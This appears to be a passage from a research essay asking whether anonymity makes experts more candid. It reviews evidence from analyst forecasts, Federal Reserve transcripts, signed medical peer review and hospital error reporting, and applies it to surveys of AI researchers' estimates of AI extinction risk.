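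The same four researchers later explained their results differently. In *Analyst Visibility and Earnings Forecasts Quality* (2023), which Cheng presented at Xiamen University, the analysts again became more accurate once their forecasts were anonymous. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may be small. The analysts also gave a broader range of forecasts and issued bolder stock recommendations and target prices. The researchers now favoured a "visibility-enhancing hypothesis", which holds that analysts who have lost some visibility work to win it back. According to Lin (2026), the study was forthcoming in the *Review of Accounting Studies* under its new title by July 2026.

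If analysts improved because nobody could pressure them, anonymity should also help an AI company employee whose employer would prefer a reassuring answer. But if they improved because they wanted to be noticed again, the gain depended on having other places to be noticed, and an employee who fills in an anonymous survey and never speaks in public doesn't have that incentive.

Changes in European regulation may account for part of the improvement, because Law found that the anonymisation in the main database affected forecasts for companies outside the United States. From 2018 the European Union's MiFID II rules made brokerages charge for research separately. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, found that the number of analysts following European companies then fell relative to the number following American ones. Those who remained followed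 fewer companies each, and may have forecast them better for that reason, whether or not their names were published. Comparing European with American forecasts would not separate this effect from that of anonymity, but comparing anonymous and named analysts who follow the same European companies largely would.

Closer scrutiny can have a similar effect to anonymity. *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* (Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng, 2020) studied a randomly assigned change that let investors get American companies' official filings faster and more cheaply. Analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate, as they did under anonymity, but also less bold. The researchers favor the explanation that analysts slanted their forecasts less, presumably because investors could now check them more easily.

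*The Value of Social Media Anonymity* examines a case in the other direction, a Chinese rule that made social media users register under their real names. Share prices then carried less information about the companies, and companies manipulated their earnings more. People may have stopped posting what they knew once the authorities could identify them. If so, the rule reduced the number of reports, whereas Thomson Reuters changed the content of forecasts that analysts would have made anyway.

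Lelkes and colleagues found that complete anonymity made students' answers less accurate, whereas the analysts were more accurate when anonymous. This may be because the analysts were anonymous only to the platform's readers. Their employers presumably still knew who had written each forecast and could compare it with the company's results, so unlike the students, the analysts had a reason to be careful.

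### When nobody can score the forecast

In the reputation theory, clients judge forecasters by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Marinovic and colleagues note that if clients never saw the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat the public view. In the earlier example, the forecaster would say 2% whatever the private evidence, because any other number could only reveal that the evidence was noisy. If the theory is right, researchers would conform more closely to the public view on extinction risk than economists do on growth.

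That prediction assumes that forecasters don't know how good their own evidence is. In a model by Prendergast and Stole, which Marinovic and colleagues also discuss, people do know this, and they exaggerate because observers judge them before the outcome is known and take an extreme position as a sign of good information. A researcher who is unsure of their own judgement might therefore stay near the consensus on AI risk, while a confident one might exaggerate their disagreement with it. Both theories require a shared view to move towards or away from. Estimates of extinction risk vary so much that the field as a whole may not have one, though a company or a circle of safety researchers might.

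The contest theory's predictions change more when forecasts are never checked against an outcome. When they are checked, an economist who predicts something absurd will almost never win, so few people make improbable forecasts. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, but a startling estimate can attract attention as soon as it is published. If reporters gave the three growth forecasts equal coverage at publication and ignored the result, the ten economists would split roughly evenly, perhaps 3, 4 and 3 instead of 2, 6 and 2. Improbable forecasts would become more common because forecasters would get the same attention whether or not they were right. The economic evidence applies more directly to short-range questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by the end of next year.

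Experts on AI risk probably reuse their published forecasts much as economic forecasters do. Hubinger, for instance, has already posted his estimate, and he would have little reason to give a different one in an anonymous survey, even if he had deliberately posted a figure somewhat different from what he believed. Anonymity could make more difference to the answers of people who have never published an estimate. Researchers could ask respondents whether they have published one and analyse the two groups separately, but the answers would also make the few people with well-known estimates easier to identify.

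## Do experts disagree less when their words will be published?

When experts argue with one another, attaching their names to their arguments may affect both what they say and how carefully they prepare it. Researchers have studied this among the officials who set American interest rates and the experts who review papers for medical journals.

### What changed when the Federal Reserve opened its records

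The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Seven of its 19 members are governors based in Washington, and the other twelve are presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join in the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives still held typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

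Members had always argued in front of colleagues who knew their names, so publication turned confidential reports into attributed ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that it would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop voicing half-formed ideas.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* by recording how often members spoke against Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. They found less spoken dissent after the 1993 change. In a VoxEU column, they added that members used to interrupt and speak spontaneously, but relied more on prepared statements afterwards.

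FOMC members disagreed more in discussion than in their official votes, which the Fed published. According to *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), whose figures Meade later corrected, members without a vote spoke against Greenspan's interest rate proposals 19.3% of the time and members with a vote 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were against the proposals. Some members therefore argued against a proposal and then voted for it. They may have been protecting their reputations, but Meade suggests they may instead have voted against a proposal only when they disagreed strongly, or wanted to support the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress.

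A fall in dissent after 1993 could also have causes unrelated to the transcripts. The economy changed, and Greenspan may have become harder to contradict. In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and concluded that leadership affected the committee's discussions more than transparency did.

### Newcomers and veterans

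*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares newcomers to the Fed with veterans among the committee members serving in late 1993, using transcripts from four years before the publication change and four years after. Newcomers have more to prove, so if publishing the transcripts made people worry about their reputations, newcomers should have changed their behaviour more than veterans, whereas a recession would probably affect both groups alike.

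The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also sorted the discussion into 40 topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. Some topics came up more often when Meade had recorded a member as disagreeing with Greenspan. They used those topics to estimate each speaker's chance of dissenting at each meeting.

In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. This looks like the move towards prepared speeches that Meade and Stasavage described. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Comparing newcomers with veterans avoids this problem if the editors treated both groups' remarks the same way.

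The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (could be chance) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (could be chance) | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | – | +3.5% |

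Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy, but a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to how the meetings work. Members spend weeks preparing their statements on the economy, so someone who wants to look competent can gather more data. In the policy discussion, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond, and anyone who disagreed risked being the only person to get it wrong. Concern for reputation can therefore make people less willing to disagree even as it leads them to prepare more.

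The 3.5% rise in the last row would remove roughly a fifth of the dissent. Before the change, the average estimated chance of not dissenting was about 86%, so a 3.5% rise adds about three percentage points and lowers the chance of dissenting from about 14% to about 11%.

However, the evidence for this fall in dissent is fragile. When Hansen and colleagues replaced their own estimate of dissent with Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant. Their own estimate also showed no significant fall for members as a whole. The fall in newcomers' questions is better evidence that publicity discouraged debate, although people can ask fewer questions without hiding an opinion.

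The evidence on preparation is also mixed. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990, when nothing relevant happened. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to veterans' after the false date, almost exactly as much as after the real change. That earlier rise may have been due to chance, but it makes the later one less convincing. In the policy discussion, newcomers' use of numbers fell relative to veterans' after the false date, so the rise after the real change is better evidence that newcomers prepared more because of the transcripts.

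To weigh the extra preparation against the conformity, Hansen and colleagues estimated each member's influence by comparing their topics with those that others discussed later. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2 to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that the preparation mattered at least as much. But newcomers who stuck to subjects that Greenspan was likely to raise anyway would also score well on this measure, so conformity may explain some of the increase.

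Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and also concluded that publicity did more good than harm. They counted members as disagreeing if the interest rate they wanted was at least a quarter of a point from the chair's proposal. After the change, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among presidents. Yet in their model of the committee, publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though less likely during booms. This was mainly because members who habitually favoured high or low rates suppressed this bias to look competent. If that is correct, publicity made members less candid but more accurate. But the researchers had to infer the right policy from their model, so this is weaker evidence than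 a comparison of growth forecasts with official figures.

### Where the disagreement can go

The transcripts were published after five years, too late to reveal the committee's plans to financial markets in time to matter, but they still named every speaker. Hansen and colleagues argue that with a delay this long, the main pressure on members comes from concern about their careers. A newcomer may well want another job in five years, when employers will be able to read what they said. A delay therefore protects speakers fully only if it lasts until they no longer care what readers think.

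Members can also keep potentially embarrassing disagreements off the record by settling them outside the meeting, as Calomiris (2020) describes. Governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993. Over the next 20 years, they cast only four, while presidents cast 72. Votes were public throughout, so publishing the transcripts doesn't obviously explain why governors dissented less. But governors work in the same place as the chairman, and one former governor recalled Greenspan visiting each of them before meetings to explain his views. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors, which suggests that these private conversations don't explain the changes among newcomers.

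The Bank of England has kept some of both benefits. Its interest rate committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay. Members still have a reason to prepare a case they can defend, and they can test it beforehand without a public record.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

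Medical journal editors ask outside experts to comment on a submitted paper and recommend whether to publish it. Traditionally, the editors don't tell the authors who the reviewers are, though leaks have exposed reviewers' names at AI conferences. Unlike the Fed, a journal can choose at random which reviewers' names to reveal.

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They asked one of the two, chosen at random, to be named to the paper's authors. Two editors then scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the reviewer had agreed to be named. The named reviews averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 would matter to an editor, and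 their margin of error rules out a difference that large. Named and anonymous reviewers also spent similar amounts of time on their reviews.

Editors scored reviews on points such as whether reviewers gave evidence for their comments, but not on whether the comments were right. An earlier experiment that van Rooyen and colleagues cite came closer to testing accuracy by having 221 reviewers comment on the same paper. Those assigned to reveal their names to the authors were no better at finding the paper's errors.

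A similar experiment at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, published in 2000, found clearer differences. The editor asked 322 reviewers whether they would reveal their names to authors, and 245 agreed. Each time one of the 245 was sent a paper, the journal randomly decided whether to reveal the reviewer's name. Signed reviews scored 3.35 for quality and unsigned ones 3.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about half the size the researchers thought would matter to an editor. Signed reviews were also slightly more polite, scoring 4.51 for tone on a five-point scale against 4.27, and took about 24 minutes longer.

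Reviewers' recommendations differed more. They advised rejecting 33% of papers when their names were hidden but only 18% when they signed. All these reviewers had agreed to sign before the journal chose which reviews would be signed, so a difference in who took part is unlikely to explain the gap. Signing probably made them more lenient, though the experiment can't show which recommendations were right. At the *BMJ*, named reviewers recommended publishing 56% of papers and anonymous ones 51%. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a gap as large as the one at the psychiatry journal.

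By the time of the next *BMJ* experiment, reviewers there routinely signed the reports that authors received. To test whether a larger audience would make a difference, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told a random group of reviewers that the journal might also publish their signed reports online. These reviewers spent 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 for the others, but the quality scores were almost the same, at 3.40 and 3.36. They recommended acceptance slightly more often than the others (62% compared with 57%), but that difference could also be chance.

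### The people who decline

In a 1999 experiment at the *BMJ*, naming reviewers most clearly affected whether they agreed to review. Of those asked to be named, 35% declined, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. The estimate of this difference is very uncertain, with a margin of error from almost zero to 24 percentage points. If one fewer person in the named group had declined, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two earlier experiments had found no significant effect on refusals. However, nine of the 44 people who declined in the named group gave opposition to open review as their main reason, enough to account for more than half of the 15-person gap between the groups.

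Refusals can introduce nonresponse bias into the advice editors receive. Suppose editors invite 100 people to review anonymously, 77 accept, and 37 of those (48%) recommend rejection. Now suppose the editors reveal reviewers' names instead, and 12 more people decline. If all 12 would have recommended rejection, 25 of the remaining 65 reviewers (38%) do so. The average quality score may not change, because editors can only score the reviews they receive. In the 1999 experiment, anonymous reviewers recommended rejection for 48% of papers, eight percentage points more than named reviewers. That gap could be chance, but if it is real, the refusals alone could explain it.

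There is no direct evidence that the people who declined were harsher critics. The psychiatry journal kept sending papers to reviewers who had refused to sign, and their reviews scored 2.78 for quality, below both the signed and unsigned reviews by those who had agreed to sign. Losing them might therefore raise the average score, but it could still hurt the journal if some of them wrote brief, blunt reviews that were correct.

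The 2010 experiment provides little evidence on whether the prospect of publication makes people refuse to review. Of the people the editors approached, 55% declined, but the editors asked them before revealing which group their paper was in, and the rate was almost identical in both groups. The most common reason was being too busy. None of those who agreed withdrew on learning that their own report might be published. However, van Rooyen and colleagues point out that these reviewers already knew their reports might appear online when they agreed, and may have been unusually careful. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much publicity affects the quality of an ordinary reviewer's work.

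### When is preparation worth the lost dissent?

Fed officials have to attend their meetings, but the newcomers asked fewer questions when their words would be published. Reviewers can decline to review, and some of those who agree become more lenient. Publicity seems to have made both groups prepare more, although the extra time reviewers spent did little to improve their reviews.

The chance that an expert reports a flaw can be written as

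p × e × v

where p is the chance that they take part, e is the chance that they notice the flaw if they do, and v is the chance that they mention it once they have noticed. Publicity may raise e, because people prepare more carefully, but lower p and v.

Suppose an anonymous reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 90% chance of mentioning it if they do, while a named reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing it and an 80% chance of mentioning it. Among people who agree to review, naming them raises the chance of a warning from 45% to 48%. But at the *BMJ* in 1999, 77% of those invited agreed to review anonymously and only 65% agreed to be named. At those rates, naming reviewers lowers the chance of a warning from each invited person from about 35% to 31%.

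The relevant comparison depends on whether anyone else can do the job. A journal can usually find another reviewer, so it may gain from naming reviewers even if some refuse, provided the replacements are equally critical. An AI company could likewise ask another outside expert to assess a new model. But if only four employees saw a safety test go wrong, an investigator can't replace those who decline to speak. Careful preparation also matters less for their evidence, since they already know what they saw.

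## Do doctors and nurses report more mistakes without their names?

A nurse who nearly gives a child ten times the right dose of morphine knows what happened, but reporting it may embarrass the nurse, the doctor who wrote the prescription and their hospital. AI company employees who see a safety test go wrong are in a similar position, because their careers depend on the organisation whose failure they would be reporting. Hospitals have collected error reports from staff for decades, and several have tried anonymous reporting.

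### Reports before and after

For three months in 2003, two units of a children's hospital in Seattle asked doctors and nurses to report errors on an anonymous electronic form instead of the usual incident form. *Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients* (Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) compared the results with incident reports from the same months of the previous four years. Staff sent 146 anonymous reports, and the researchers judged that 131 of them described errors. That is 2.41 errors per 100 days that patients spent in the units, almost the same as the earlier rate of 2.40.

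However, a third of the earlier reports concerned mislabelled laboratory samples and similar mix-ups, which the hospital had been encouraging staff to record. Leaving these out seems fair, because laboratory workers wrote most of them and the researchers had asked only doctors and nurses to use the anonymous form. The earlier rate then falls to 1.56, which makes the anonymous rate 54% higher, but the whole increase depends on leaving those reports out.

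Reports of near-misses, which are errors caught before they reached the patient, tripled and account for nearly half of the increase. Reports of errors that reached a patient rose by 32%. Reports of serious errors rose from 0.23 to 0.37 per 100 patient-days, but there were only 20 in the anonymous group, so that rise could be due to chance. Anonymity might well make the most difference for near-misses, which are easy to keep quiet about because often nobody else notices them. But they are also the events that a busy nurse is most likely to think aren't worth filling out a form for.

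The researchers had made reporting easier as well as anonymous. They put the form on nearly every computer in the two units, trained the staff and kept promoting the system while it ran. Reports also went first to the research team instead of the hospital's managers. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of anonymity and convenience. They also couldn't tell whether doctors or nurses had sent the reports, because the form had no question about the reporter's job.

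Other hospitals have recorded much larger increases, but they also changed several things at once. Staff at a children's practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, reported five errors in the year before an anonymous reporting system began and 216 in the two and a half years after, according to Becker's ASC's *Anonymous non punitive error reporting can boost reporting frequency*. That is about 17 times as many per year. But the practice also promised not to punish anyone and set up a team to analyse the errors and recommend changes. The most common errors were misfiled or wrongly entered patient information, according to HealthDay's *Nonpunitive Method Improves Medical Error Reporting*, and few people would expect to lose their job over these.

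Unal and Intepeler (2020) found in *Medical error reporting software program development* that the rate of medication error reports rose by 234% when an anonymous web form replaced a written one in a hospital's children's units. They had visited every unit to introduce the new form.

The design of a reporting form may affect how many errors people report. *Voluntary anonymous reporting of medical errors for neonatal intensive care* (Suresh, Horbar and colleagues, 2004) describes a website where 739 health professionals at 54 hospitals could report errors in the care of newborn babies. For the first 17 months, people described events in their own words and sent 522 reports, or about 31 a month. For the next ten months, they filled in a structured form and sent 708, or about 71 a month. Reporting was anonymous throughout, so anonymity can't explain why the monthly number more than doubled.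 The new form may have been quicker to fill in, or people may have got used to the website.

Reporting can rise even as a smaller share of reports is anonymous. Children's National, a hospital system in Washington, set out in 2014 to double its safety reports within three years. Crandall, Almuhanna and colleagues describe in *10,000 Good Catches* how it shortened the form, trained managers not to punish honest mistakes and told staff what happened to their reports. Annual reports rose from 4,668 to 10,971, while the anonymous share fell from 52% to 16%. Those figures imply that anonymous reports fell from roughly 2,400 to 1,800 a year and named ones rose from roughly 2,200 to 9,200.

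Staff there could still leave out their names, but most apparently stopped feeling the need to. However, departments had targets for the number of reports, and some of the extra reports may have been trivial ones that staff sent to meet the targets.

In *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, Vijayan and Limon (2022) used teaching, direct feedback and a financial incentive to encourage reporting by trainee doctors at another children's hospital. Reports rose from no more than two a month to an average of about ten.

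### How much still goes unreported

Taylor and colleagues cite estimates that ordinary incident reports capture between 1 and 10% of errors. If that is right, their anonymous system captured only between 1.5 and 15%, even with the 54% increase.

Studies that look for errors in other ways also suggest that staff don't report most of them. In *Preventable harm occurring to critically ill children* (Larsen, Donaldson and Parker, 2007), trained doctors and nurses searched patients' charts in a children's intensive care unit and found about 20 errors per 100 patient-days, more than three quarters of them harmless. The anonymous system in Seattle received about three reports per 100 patient-days from the hospital's infant intensive care unit. The two hospitals may have had different error rates and counted errors differently, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole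 gap.

Researchers who interviewed families at four children's hospitals found error rates five times as high as those from incident reports, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Families detect errors hospital incident reports miss* (2017).

An anonymous system can therefore collect useful reports and still miss most of what happens. Grant and Larsen set one up in a children's intensive care unit, where bedside staff judged how much harm each event had done. They concluded in *Effect of an anonymous reporting system on near-miss and harmful medical error* (2007) that it captured near-misses and harmful events effectively. The system could still have missed many events of both kinds, and the finding doesn't show that staff would have withheld reports if they had been required to give their names.

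Ricci, Goldman and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of adverse event reporting in paediatric cardiac intensive care*, compared two databases from the same London unit between 1998 and 2001. The hospital's official database was not anonymous, and its 112 reports came mostly from nurses. The other was anonymous, and a senior doctor compiled its 143 reports on daily ward rounds. Only 44 events appeared in both.

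This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many events both databases missed. The doctor recorded 44 of the 112 events in the official database, or 39%. If the doctor also recorded 39% of all the events in the unit, there were about 364 (143 ÷ 0.39). The two databases together contained 211, so they would have missed about 150. The true total would be higher if the nurses and the doctor both tended to record the most conspicuous events, and lower if they tended to notice different ones. An AI company could make the same kind of estimate by comparing employees' reports of safety failures with failures its automatic monitoring detected.

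The comparison is weaker evidence about anonymity because the people reporting also had different jobs. Nurses spend more time with patients than senior doctors do, and probably see different mistakes.

Anonymous reports can also be harder to interpret. The Seattle reports named no patients or staff, so reviewers couldn't look up the medical records when a description was unclear. Aviation's confidential system avoids this problem by allowing follow-up calls.

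### Reasons for not reporting

*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 studies of why health workers do or don't report incidents. Of the 748 mentions of barriers it counted, 161 were about fear of the consequences, such as blame or a lawsuit, more than any other category, and only 22 were about a lack of anonymity or confidentiality.

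The studies mentioned the time it takes to fill in a report or the pressure of other work 79 times. They mentioned a lack of feedback or a low opinion of reporting, often based on a belief that it changes nothing, another 79 times. Fear came up about as often as all of these combined.

These counts show what researchers wrote about, which isn't necessarily what stops people from reporting. In 12 mentions, fear made no difference, and in 13 it made people more likely to report, perhaps because they worried about being blamed for staying silent. Archer and colleagues also left out studies that tested ways to increase reporting, so their review can't show how many more reports a hospital would get if it removed the fear.

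When researchers ask clinicians directly what discourages them from reporting, fear often ranks only slightly above other obstacles, such as long forms and a lack of feedback. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* concerns accidents in which nurses came into contact with patients' blood. Of the nurses surveyed, 59% said a no-blame policy would make them more likely to report, and 59% chose anonymous or confidential reporting. But 55% chose feedback on what happened to their reports, 49% chose shorter forms, and 47% chose having someone cover their ward while they wrote. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31% of staff said a lack of feedback discouraged them, and 30% blamed long or complicated forms.

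People may also give inaccurate reasons for not reporting mistakes. Someone who was afraid might say they were too busy, and someone who couldn't be bothered might blame a punitive employer.

Some barriers to reporting would remain even if reports were perfectly anonymous. *Underreporting of medical errors affecting children is a significant problem* summarises a 2004 survey by Taylor and others on the reasons for underreporting. In that survey, 41% of doctors and nurses cited uncertainty about what counts as an error, and 37% cited worry about implicating other people.

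An anonymous report can still expose the colleague whose mistake it describes. An AI company employee may likewise worry that reporting a skipped safety test will expose whoever skipped it.

Many health workers who don't use the official form still tell somebody about an error. *Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* covers 247 staff who had come across an error in the previous two years. Of these, 86% had reported it informally, for instance by word of mouth, but only 56% had used the form. Among doctors, 64% had reported informally and 24% had used the form. People who tell a colleague in person are not hiding who they are, so they may be avoiding the paperwork, or a permanent record that managers can read.

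### Who answers when a survey is more private

None of these hospitals randomised which staff could report anonymously. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) did randomise privacy, but in a postal survey of patients (*Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*). They wrote to 324 men who had served in the American forces around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. The questions covered sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health.

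The researchers needed to know who had replied so that they could send reminders to the others. The first group's questionnaires carried an identifying number. For the second group, the number was only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire when they opened it. The third group returned an unmarked questionnaire and mailed a numbered card separately, so nobody could connect the two.

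| | Number on questionnaire | Number on envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| Of those who replied: | | | |
| Reported sexual abuse | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57% | 59% | 76% |
| Showed signs of depression | 51% | 48% | 35% |

The differences in response rates could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 13 points. The size of the payment had a clearer effect, with 68% of the men replying when they received $20 and 53% when they received $10. Privacy also didn't significantly change how many sensitive questions people skipped.

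Reports of sexual abuse were highest in the envelope group, even though the postcard group had more privacy. A difference in who replied may explain this. Murdoch and colleagues had printed a code on each questionnaire that gave a few facts from official records, such as whether the man was over 50, but was too general to identify him. This let them compare those who replied with those who didn't, even in the anonymous group. In the envelope group, 65% of those who replied had used the veterans' mental health services in the past year, compared with 35% of those who didn't. In the postcard group, the figures were 33% and 45%.

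The researchers had no records of abuse, so they couldn't tell which estimate was closest to the truth. Even the highest estimate may be too low, because they had found in another study that veterans underreported sexual assault in the military by a factor of three when using the envelope method. With fewer than 70 replies in each group and many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance.

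Anonymity can therefore reduce nonresponse bias or overcorrect for it. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees have seen a safety lapse, and everyone who answers a survey answers honestly. If five of those 20 and 40 of the other employees answer a named survey, 11% of respondents report a lapse. If 18 of the 20 and the same 40 others answer an anonymous survey, 31% do, which overstates the true figure of 20%.

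### What doctors tell researchers and patients

Even when doctors aren't anonymous, they may give different people different estimates of how long a dying patient will live. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), the physicians Lamont and Christakis telephoned doctors who had referred cancer patients to hospices in Chicago. (This Lamont is not the economist who studied forecasters' ages.) They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient would live and, about two minutes later, what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on an estimate.

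The doctors gave the researchers an estimate for 300 patients. They would have given 37% of these patients the same figure, 28% a longer one, 12% a shorter one and 23% no figure. Doctors who had less than 50% confidence in their estimate had about four times the odds of withholding it rather than sharing it frankly.

The researchers knew which doctors they were calling, and patients know their own doctors, so anonymity can't explain the difference. The doctors also only predicted what they would say, and some may have forgotten their first answer. But forgetting would not obviously produce more than twice as many overestimates as underestimates. Kindness seems at least as likely a motive as reputation, since patients often want their doctors to be optimistic.

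An AI researcher might likewise give a frightened relative a lower estimate of the risk than they would give a colleague. If so, an anonymous survey could get franker answers than a television interview mainly because other researchers are asking the questions. A confidential survey by the same researchers might then get equally frank answers.

Even if the doctors had been frank, their patients would have had a poor idea of how long they had to live. The doctors gave the researchers a median estimate of 75 days and would have given patients a median of 90, but the median patient lived only 26. The doctors' sincere estimates were thus about 49 days too long, more than three times the 15 days they would knowingly have added for patients. The two sets of estimates cover slightly different groups, because some patients would have received no figure.

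## How far can anonymous surveys of AI researchers and staff be trusted?

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, 15% of those whose addresses worked. The median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

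AI Impacts told the researchers that it would anonymise the results it published. But it may well have been able to match answers to names itself, because it emailed each researcher a private link and offered $50 for replying. The answers were therefore probably confidential rather than anonymous, as the first section uses those terms. The difference may not matter much for most researchers, since they have more to fear from their employers and colleagues than from AI Impacts.

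Other groups have answered similar questions in smaller surveys. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered researchers at AI safety and governance organisations. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger sent two questions to a similar group that also included OpenAI staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, released in September 2026, covers national security professionals such as former officials and retired officers, so it is poor evidence of what people at AI companies believe. The institute kept individual answers confidential and published only totals and some unattributed quotations.

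| Survey | Replies | Central result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | Median 5% or 10% for extinction or similar |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Median 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Median 30% for a drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended |
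| Institute for Security and Technology, April to July 2026 | 111 | 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050 |

None of these surveys randomly assigned people to answer either by name or anonymously, so they can't measure how much anonymity changes estimates of AI risk. The evidence on that question is indirect.

### Signs of pressure

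AI researchers may have a reason to understate the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on catastrophic risk often meets with scepticism, even from experts. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A researcher who thinks the risk is high might reasonably expect some colleagues to consider that view naive, although many respondents may have been thinking of the general public's concerns.

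In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that its respondents' strong agreement on mandatory regulation, given in anonymised answers, had not led to broad public calls for it from people in their field. Fear of speaking out could explain this. But campaigning for regulation takes much more time than ticking a box in favour of it, and perhaps a change of career, so many people would only tick the box even if they had no fear of speaking out.

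Bensinger's survey comes a little closer to a test, because respondents could choose whether to state their employer. Seventeen of the 44 didn't, and Bensinger removed everyone's name before publishing the answers. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger gave averages by group for the question in the table above. Those who hadn't stated an employer averaged 45%. The five who said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger also worked, averaged 80%, and the other 22 averaged 28%.

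The gap between 45% and 28% is consistent with people being franker when they hide their employer's name. But it would also appear if five or six of the 17 respondents who left the employer field blank worked at MIRI and shared their colleagues' views. That is quite possible, because 17 people at MIRI received the survey and only five respondents named it as their employer. Or people with high estimates may have been more inclined to leave the field blank, but would have given the same estimates even if they had filled it in.

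Readers of Bensinger's survey discussed whether people give lower estimates in public. One reader, who had collected earlier estimates, ranked the survey's results about fourth highest of roughly 15, which seemed to support the idea. But the same reader noted that three earlier anonymised surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, a difference that pressure on named speakers can't explain.

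Another reader, who took part in the August 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions on which they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They worried about making themselves or their community look weird. They thought the survey was anonymised, and gave the 65% anyway. In conversation, they had caught themselves giving unusually low estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive to people they thought a high estimate would put off. One person's recollection is thin evidence, but it suggests that people can give estimates in a private survey that they would soften face to face, even if they still feel some discomfort.

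### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly varied the wording of a question, but not anonymity. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
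| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of the first. Yet the people who were asked it gave answers with a mean three points higher and a median twice as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the group's 2022 survey. Mentioning a loss of control probably helped people imagine how a catastrophe might happen.

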